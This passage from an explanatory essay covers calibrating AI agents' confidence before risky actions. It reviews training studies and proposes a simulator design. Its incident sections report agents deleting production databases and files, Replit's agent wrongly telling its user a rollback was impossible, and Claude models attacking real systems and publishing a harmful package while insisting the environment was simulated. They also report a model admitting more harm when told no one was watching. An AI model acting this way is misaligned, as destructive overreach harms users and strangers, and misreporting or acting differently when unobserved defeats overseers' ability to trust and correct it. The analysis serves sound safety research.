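In two more realistic tasks, Ding and colleagues had to estimate the numbers. In one, the agent answered questions about obscure facts and could look each one up for a reduced reward. They asked the model how confident it was of answering unaided, then corrected its stated confidence using a record of how often it had been right at that level of confidence. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. Given the corrected figure, the agent looked things up more often when doing so reduced the reward only slightly, and less often when the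 reduction was large. But its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, and on 1,000 questions some of that gain could be luck.

In the other task, the agent had to write code to load a data file whose format it could partly guess from the file's name. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code and see what happened, and the relative penalties for the two varied. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on the final reward, minus the penalties for testing, always tested before running anything, even when the penalty for running was small. An agent trained with estimated probabilities for each format changed its behaviour with the penalties and earned a slightly higher reward (0.268 compared with 0.259).

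These gains are small, but the first agent's behavior suggests that an agent may not learn the right evidence threshold from rewards alone. That agent saw the costs and had trained on the same files, yet it still settled on one rule for every case.

### Paying for honest confidence

An agent can weigh its uncertainty only if its estimate of that uncertainty is roughly right. Statisticians judge such estimates with scoring rules, which turn a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probability.

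The best-known example is the Brier score, (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the stated chance of success and *a* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose a command works 80% of the time.

| Stated chance of success | Penalty if it works | Penalty if it fails | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

If the true chance is *p*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The error has to be squared because a penalty equal to the distance between *q* and *a* would train the agent to exaggerate its confidence. If the true chance were 80%, claiming certainty would then give an average penalty of 0.20, while reporting 80% would give 0.32.

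A model trained only on the Brier score could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding one point for a correct answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right, stated with confidence *p*, then scores *p*² on average, so the model's reward rises with both accuracy and calibration. They prove that this works for the Brier score but not for every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence.

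The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had too little evidence. After ordinary training for correct answers, the model was right 63% of the time, and its average calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and accuracy) was 0.37. A model with that accuracy would have the same error if it claimed to be certain of every answer. With the Brier term, accuracy was almost the same, at 62%, and the calibration error fell to 0.03. In mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

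On six other sets of questions, the model trained with the Brier term had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinarily trained model. Damani and colleagues say such errors are often still high in absolute terms. The model could also be highly confident in two answers that contradicted each other.

The Brier score is also fairly insensitive to the differences in probability that matter most for a dangerous action. Suppose a purge fails 1% of the time and the agent says 0.1%. The error adds only 0.00008 to its average penalty, so training will hardly correct it. But 0.1% is below the break-even rate for a loss of 500 hours, so an agent that acted on that figure would run the purge and lose about four hours each time on average.

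### Learning from educated guesses

Training can also show a model what a good reasoner would conclude from the same evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended flights to a simulated customer over five rounds. In each round, the model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the customer preferred. It was never told the customer's preferences for price, duration, stops and departure time. Because there were only 624 possible customers, a program could calculate exactly how likely each one was after every round.

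Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of each model on the customer's actual choices and another on the program's recommendations, many of which were wrong in the early rounds. The copies trained on the recommendations did better. With Gemma 2 9B, accuracy after five rounds was 37% without training, 61% after training on the customer's choices and 76% after training on the program's recommendations. The program scored 81%.

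This is the lucky-guess problem again. After one round, nobody could know whether the customer minds a stopover, so a model that copies the right answer learns to name flights that its evidence doesn't support. A model that copies the program instead learns to make the best use of what it has seen so far. Qiu and colleagues had predicted the result on similar grounds, and ruled out two other explanations.

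This training taught the model to update its beliefs but not to decide when they were firm enough to act on, which the server agent also has to do. The model had to recommend a flight in every round and couldn't ask for another round first.

### Confidence from a record of past runs

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes XConf, a system that improves an agent's confidence estimates without changing the model. XConf records how confident the agent was on each past task and whether it succeeded. After a new task, it finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the agent stated a similar confidence and calculates what fraction succeeded. It also shows the model some of this history, asks for a revised confidence, and averages that with the success rate.

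In one of their examples, an agent ordered groceries and was 90% confident because every request had returned a success code. But the agent had left out the delivery date, so the service filled in that day's date, which was wrong. The agent noted for the record that success codes don't verify the result. The same lesson applies to an agent that judges a purge by the command's exit code.

On AppWorld's everyday digital tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 80.5% of the time. Discarding the 10% of runs with the lowest XConf confidence raised the success rate among the rest to 89.2%. The rate would have been 89.4% if every discarded run had been a failure, so nearly all of them were failures.

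Something other than the agent has to grade its past runs. When Zhang and colleagues let the model grade its own runs, its estimates were worse than with no grades, because it marked its confident mistakes as successes. An independent grader that was right 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit. Records from another model or another type of task also helped less than records of the agent's own runs on the same type of task.

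Such a record could supply a prior for the purge, which three runs can't. But even 50 successes out of 50 leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate, far above the 0.2% the purge requires. XConf also produces its estimate after the agent has finished, so the estimate can be used to withhold a piece of code but not to stop a deletion.

### A proposal for training on this question

None of these studies trained an agent to decide whether a few successes justify a risky plan. The design proposed below combines their methods to do this, but nobody has tested it yet.

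The simulator would contain many commands. Some would always work, and others would fail half the time, one time in ten or one time in a thousand. The agent would have to run tests to find out which kind it had. Because the simulator draws each command from a known mix, it could compute the exact posterior after every run, even when results vary by chance. Some tests should be uninformative, such as a purge on read-only disks, so that the agent can't succeed just by counting tests.

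The stakes and the time testing takes would also have to vary, or the agent would probably learn one fixed rule, as it did with the data files. The table shows the average gain in hours from each choice for the agent that began 90% sure the purge was always safe and has seen three clean runs. It assumes that the disk fills only once.

| Loss if the purge fails | Time per test | Purge now | Test further, then decide | Decline |
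|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 0.01 hours | −1.7 | **+0.69** | 0 |
| 500 hours | 0.1 hours | −1.7 | −0.1 | **0** |
| 50 hours | 0.1 hours | **+0.72** | +0.71 | 0 |

The best decision differs across the three rows, even though the evidence is the same. The trainer could score each choice by how far it falls short of the best one in its row. Purging in the first case would lose 2.4 points for false trust, and declining in the third would lose 0.72 for excess caution. The scores would not depend on luck, because they would be the same whatever happened to the data in that run. Training needs the third kind of case as much as the first, since the game-playing model that researchers fine-tuned only on examples with a check went on to play worse.

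Hidden changes of scope would be the hardest part to build. The production server would differ from the test machines in a way that matters in some episodes, and only in irrelevant ways in others. The agent could discover the difference by reading the configuration or doing a dry run, but not by repeating its old test. An update could also change a command halfway through an episode.

To train an agent to state its confidence accurately enough for high-stakes decisions, a trainer could ask it to estimate a command's chance of failure before it learns the stakes. A program would then draw a gain and a loss at random, run the command only if the estimate was below the break-even rate, and score the agent on the average result. As with the Brier score, the agent would do best by reporting its true estimate, but if the program often drew large losses, the difference between 0.1% and 1% would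 greatly affect the score.

A fair test would use kinds of commands that were absent from training and report false trust and excess caution separately. To show that the agent destroys data in fewer than 0.2% of episodes, a tester would need about 1,500 episodes without a loss. The test should also compare the agent with a simple program that computes the posterior, since there would be little reason to use a trained agent that can't beat the program on new commands.

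### Would the training transfer to real tools?

There is some encouraging evidence that this training can transfer to new domains. Sin and colleagues trained only on games, yet accuracy on the kitchen tasks rose by 14 to 33 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues trained a Gemma model on flights, and its accuracy at recommending real products from an online shop rose from 54% to 73%, though a model trained directly on shopping did better.

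But in Sin and colleagues' experiments, knowing when to stop transferred, while knowing where to look, the more important skill for the purge, did not. The trained agents' steps were no more informative than those of the untrained agents. In a further test, the researchers changed the training so that the teacher rejected uninformative steps. The share of useful steps rose from 21% to 28% on the training games but hardly changed on the other two benchmarks.

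An agent trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mix of cases. If 90% of the simulated commands are always safe, the agent will expect the same of real ones, whether or not that is true. Such expectations can matter a lot. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated customers with 500 people, the untrained models immediately did well, apparently because they already expected people to want cheap flights, but they didn't improve as they saw more choices. The trained models improved, but only some overtook the untrained ones. A trainer could take the mix from real failure records, or supply it in the prompt for each type of command, as Ding and colleagues did with file formats.

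Simulated tasks also come with a complete list of possible explanations. An agent that has learned to act once it has ruled out all but one explanation could therefore be confidently wrong on a server where the true explanation isn't on its list.

The models these four groups trained all had nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) or fewer, which is small by current standards. Larger models may need less of this training or learn more from it.

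### Would stated confidence govern action?

Damani and colleagues reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, but the reward doesn't depend on what the model does next. An agent trained this way could learn to say "there is a 5% chance that this destroys the data" and run the command anyway.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. The models mostly declined the questions on which they had been least confident. The researchers then directly altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. Strengthening the pattern associated with high confidence made the model decline less often, and weakening it made the model decline more often. A model's stated confidence also helped predict when it would decline,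 although it was a poorer predictor of which answers were right than the probabilities the model assigned to them.

Declining a quiz question is easy, however, and the prompt had told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry. In Sin and colleagues' longer tasks, untrained models often wrote that several answers were possible and then chose one. Rewarding only the accuracy of the written line didn't fix this. One model's accuracy stayed the same on the training games and fell from 34% to 20% in the kitchens. Rewarding only the action worked much better, which suggests that a trainer who wants a model's confidence to guide its actions has to reward the actions.

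*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, by Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), looked for the same connection inside the models from the flight experiment. They used simple statistical tools to estimate, from each model's internal activity, what it had inferred about the customer. The model trained on the program's guesses chose about as well as its inferences allowed, while the model trained on right answers had inferred more than its choices reflected. Transplanting inferences from the first model into the second improved the second model's choices, but not to the first model's level, so the first had also learned to use its inferences better.

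Instead of leaving the decision to the model, a developer could have a separate program compare the model's stated chance of failure with the break-even rate and block the command if the chance is too high. Qiu and colleagues found some support for this approach. When they asked models to state a customer's preferences and let a program choose the flight, the choices were generally better than those the models made themselves. But the program still depends on the accuracy of the model's estimate. Damani and colleagues' calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions might be tolerable for a command that loses five hours if it fails, because the break-even rate is 17% and most estimates will be well above or well below it, but the same error is about a hundred times the break-even rate for the purge.

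## Deployment records: accidents and long runs without one

Since mid-2025, several people have published accounts of coding agents destroying real files and databases they had been allowed to work on. In three of the best-known cases, a check lasting a few seconds would probably have prevented the loss or shown how to undo it.

### A deletion meant only for staging

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane describes how a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, the company he founded, which makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. It met a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It found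 an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and the database and its backups were deleted in nine seconds.

The agent had observed only a credentials error in staging. When Crane asked it to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether other environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. Looking up which environments used the volume would have tested the guess without deleting anything. The documentation warned that the request permanently deletes a volume and all its data. A Railway employee quotes that warning in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a customer who had lost a volume to the same request eleven days earlier.

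The same deletion had a different effect in Railway's dashboard, where users had 48 hours to undo it. Someone who had deleted and restored three volumes there would have had three observations supporting the rule "deletions can be undone", but the rule would have been wrong for deletions requested by a program.

Crane had also relied on an untested belief. He had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed but that the company hadn't made the choice obvious. Either way, no number of successful domain changes could have revealed what else the token allowed.

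Railway later recovered the data. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions requested by programs now have the same 48-hour delay as those made in the dashboard. An agent can still make the same wrong guess, but its owner has two days to undo the deletion, so the loss is much smaller.

### An empty query and an empty folder

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. Fortune (2025) reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes. SaaStr writes that the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. It is unclear what the agent concluded from those results. An empty result can mean that the database contains nothing, that the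 query is faulty, or that it looks in the wrong place. Counting the records directly would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Lemkin's team had made an assumption of its own, that development work and live data used separate databases. They used the same one.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway and recovered the data. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks, so it had dismissed a reliable effect without evidence. If Lemkin had believed the agent, its excess caution could have made the loss permanent.

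Replit responded by separating the development and production databases and giving the agent the documentation. According to Replit, the agent can no longer modify the production database. But when the user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production, including deleted columns and tables. An agent that wrongly believes a column is unused could therefore still cause data loss if the user publishes without checking.

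The third case, also from July 2025, involves an agent that did check its work. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. Vanlightly's *Remediation* reports that the command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded. It then moved each file to the folder that didn't exist. It listed the files in the original folder, found none, and declared this stage complete.

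The original folder would have been empty whether the files had arrived or vanished, so checking it could not have shown the agent that it was wrong. Listing the new folder would have exposed the problem, and doing so before the first move would have saved the files. According to Slashdot, only the last file survived, apparently because each move overwrote the file before it. After several failed searches, the agent told Gupta that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently".

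### Told that the internet was simulated

These agents assumed too much from too few observations. An agent can also discount plenty of observations because they contradict its instructions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

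Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, an online library that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic then showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model could interpret the evidence without the earlier context.

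An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. A perfect replica would answer every request as the real internet does, so no answer could count against this explanation. The model should have given the explanation a very low probability from the start, because hardly anyone could build such a replica. It eventually identified its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on.

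An instruction saying that the environment is simulated is evidence, and an agent has good reason to trust it at first. Suppose the agent starts 99% sure of a simulation, which is odds of 99 to 1. Three independent observations, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, change those odds to 99 to 1,000, leaving a 9% chance of a simulation. So a few observations of this kind should outweigh even an instruction the agent strongly trusts. An agent should be far more than 99% sure of a simulation before launching an attack that would harm strangers if the internet were real.

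### Survival as proof of safety

Replit's and Railway's customers got their data back, and both companies changed their products. After a narrow escape, organisations often conclude instead that the risk is acceptable. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the American space shuttle's boosters. On several flights, hot gas eroded the rings or leaked past them, but every shuttle returned, and managers came to accept the damage. On 28 January 1986, a joint failed on the shuttle Challenger, and all seven people on board died.

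The night before Challenger's launch, engineers warned that cold might stop the O-rings from sealing. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, and among those flights damage showed no clear relation to temperature. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) also included the flights without damage. Rings had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. The temperature on the morning of the launch was close to freezing, far colder than for any earlier flight.

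Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) to treating partial erosion as a safety margin. The designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that they didn't understand the joint. He also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly among engineers, to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Twenty-four flights without a loss put an upper bound of 12% on that chance, which is too high to settle the dispute. By the rule of three, supporting the managers' figure would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

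Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this habit in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, people rated a manager who had skipped investigating a possible design fault in a spacecraft. Their ratings were almost as high when the fault appeared and only luck saved the mission as when nothing went wrong.

In another experiment, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover. They learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe dust storm, and that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving on had a 38% chance of ending the mission. Half of them also learned that the rover had already come through storms undamaged. About 75% of those participants chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

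In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen explain that both groups accepted that the risk was 40%, but the participants who knew of the earlier storms were more comfortable with it. Past survival could be a good reason to doubt the 40% figure, because if it were right, a rover would get through three severe storms only 22% of the time.

Near misses don't always have this effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people become more cautious when they can see how close they came to disaster. That must have been obvious to Crane and Lemkin. If the agent's guess had hit a volume that nobody used, its owner would have seen only a completed task.

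### Counting driverless miles

Road safety researchers can calculate accident rates because they record the distance driven as well as the number of accidents. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how many failure-free miles driverless cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that they fail no more often than human drivers in the United States. They used the method behind the rule of three, with miles in place of trials.

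| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a single event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Suppose a large fleet of driverless taxis has covered 270 million miles and caused 82% fewer injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance.

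The two distances are close, but the fleet's result concerns injuries rather than deaths. The figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. Even then, the record would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers.

A reduction in injuries can be detected sooner than a reduction in deaths because injuries are about 70 times as common. At the national rates in the table, human drivers would cause about 208 injuries and three deaths over 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave about 37 injuries, far too few for luck to explain. The same reduction would leave an average of about half a death. The chance of seeing no deaths would then be 59%, but drivers at the human rate would also have none 5% of the time.

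Such an injury record would make a low death rate more plausible but would not prove it, because a car that avoids most ordinary collisions could still have a rare fatal fault. Similarly, an agent whose web requests seldom fail may still delete the wrong database. A fleet's miles also come from particular roads and past software versions, so they are weaker evidence about a new city or next month's update.

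### Missing successes and unreliable explanations

We can't make a similar calculation from the three agent accidents, because nobody has published how many times agents have safely deleted a volume, cleared a database or moved a folder. The accidents are also a selected sample, since cases that nobody writes about are unlikely to enter collections such as the AI Incident Database. Its entry on Gupta's lost files, *Incident 1178*, lists a single news report. The Railway customer who lost a volume on 13 April got a reply in a support thread, while Crane's post about the same kind of deletion spread widely, and Railway changed its software within days.

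A hosting company could count the deletion requests it receives but would still have to find out which were mistakes. Even a developer with complete transcripts can struggle to count failures. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. That rate, about one incident in 47,000 runs, is not the chance that a model attacks a real system when it has real access and believes it doesn't, because many of those runs may never have reached the internet. The search had also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

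An agent's own account of its reasons can't fill these gaps. The PocketOS agent wrote its confession after the deletion, in reply to a question from Crane. Its statement that it "guessed" fits what it did, but so would other explanations. Replit's agent was wrong about something as simple as whether a rollback would work. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now regrets relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

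Rerunning an agent with one fact changed gives better evidence of whether its stated belief influenced its actions. Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief may have been partly a justification for continuing. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so that assumption does seem to have influenced its actions.

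The same method could test the PocketOS agent's explanation. An investigator could restart the agent just before the deletion, on a copy of the system, with a note saying that production uses the same volume. If the agent still sent the deletion request, a wrong guess about scope would not be enough to explain the accident.
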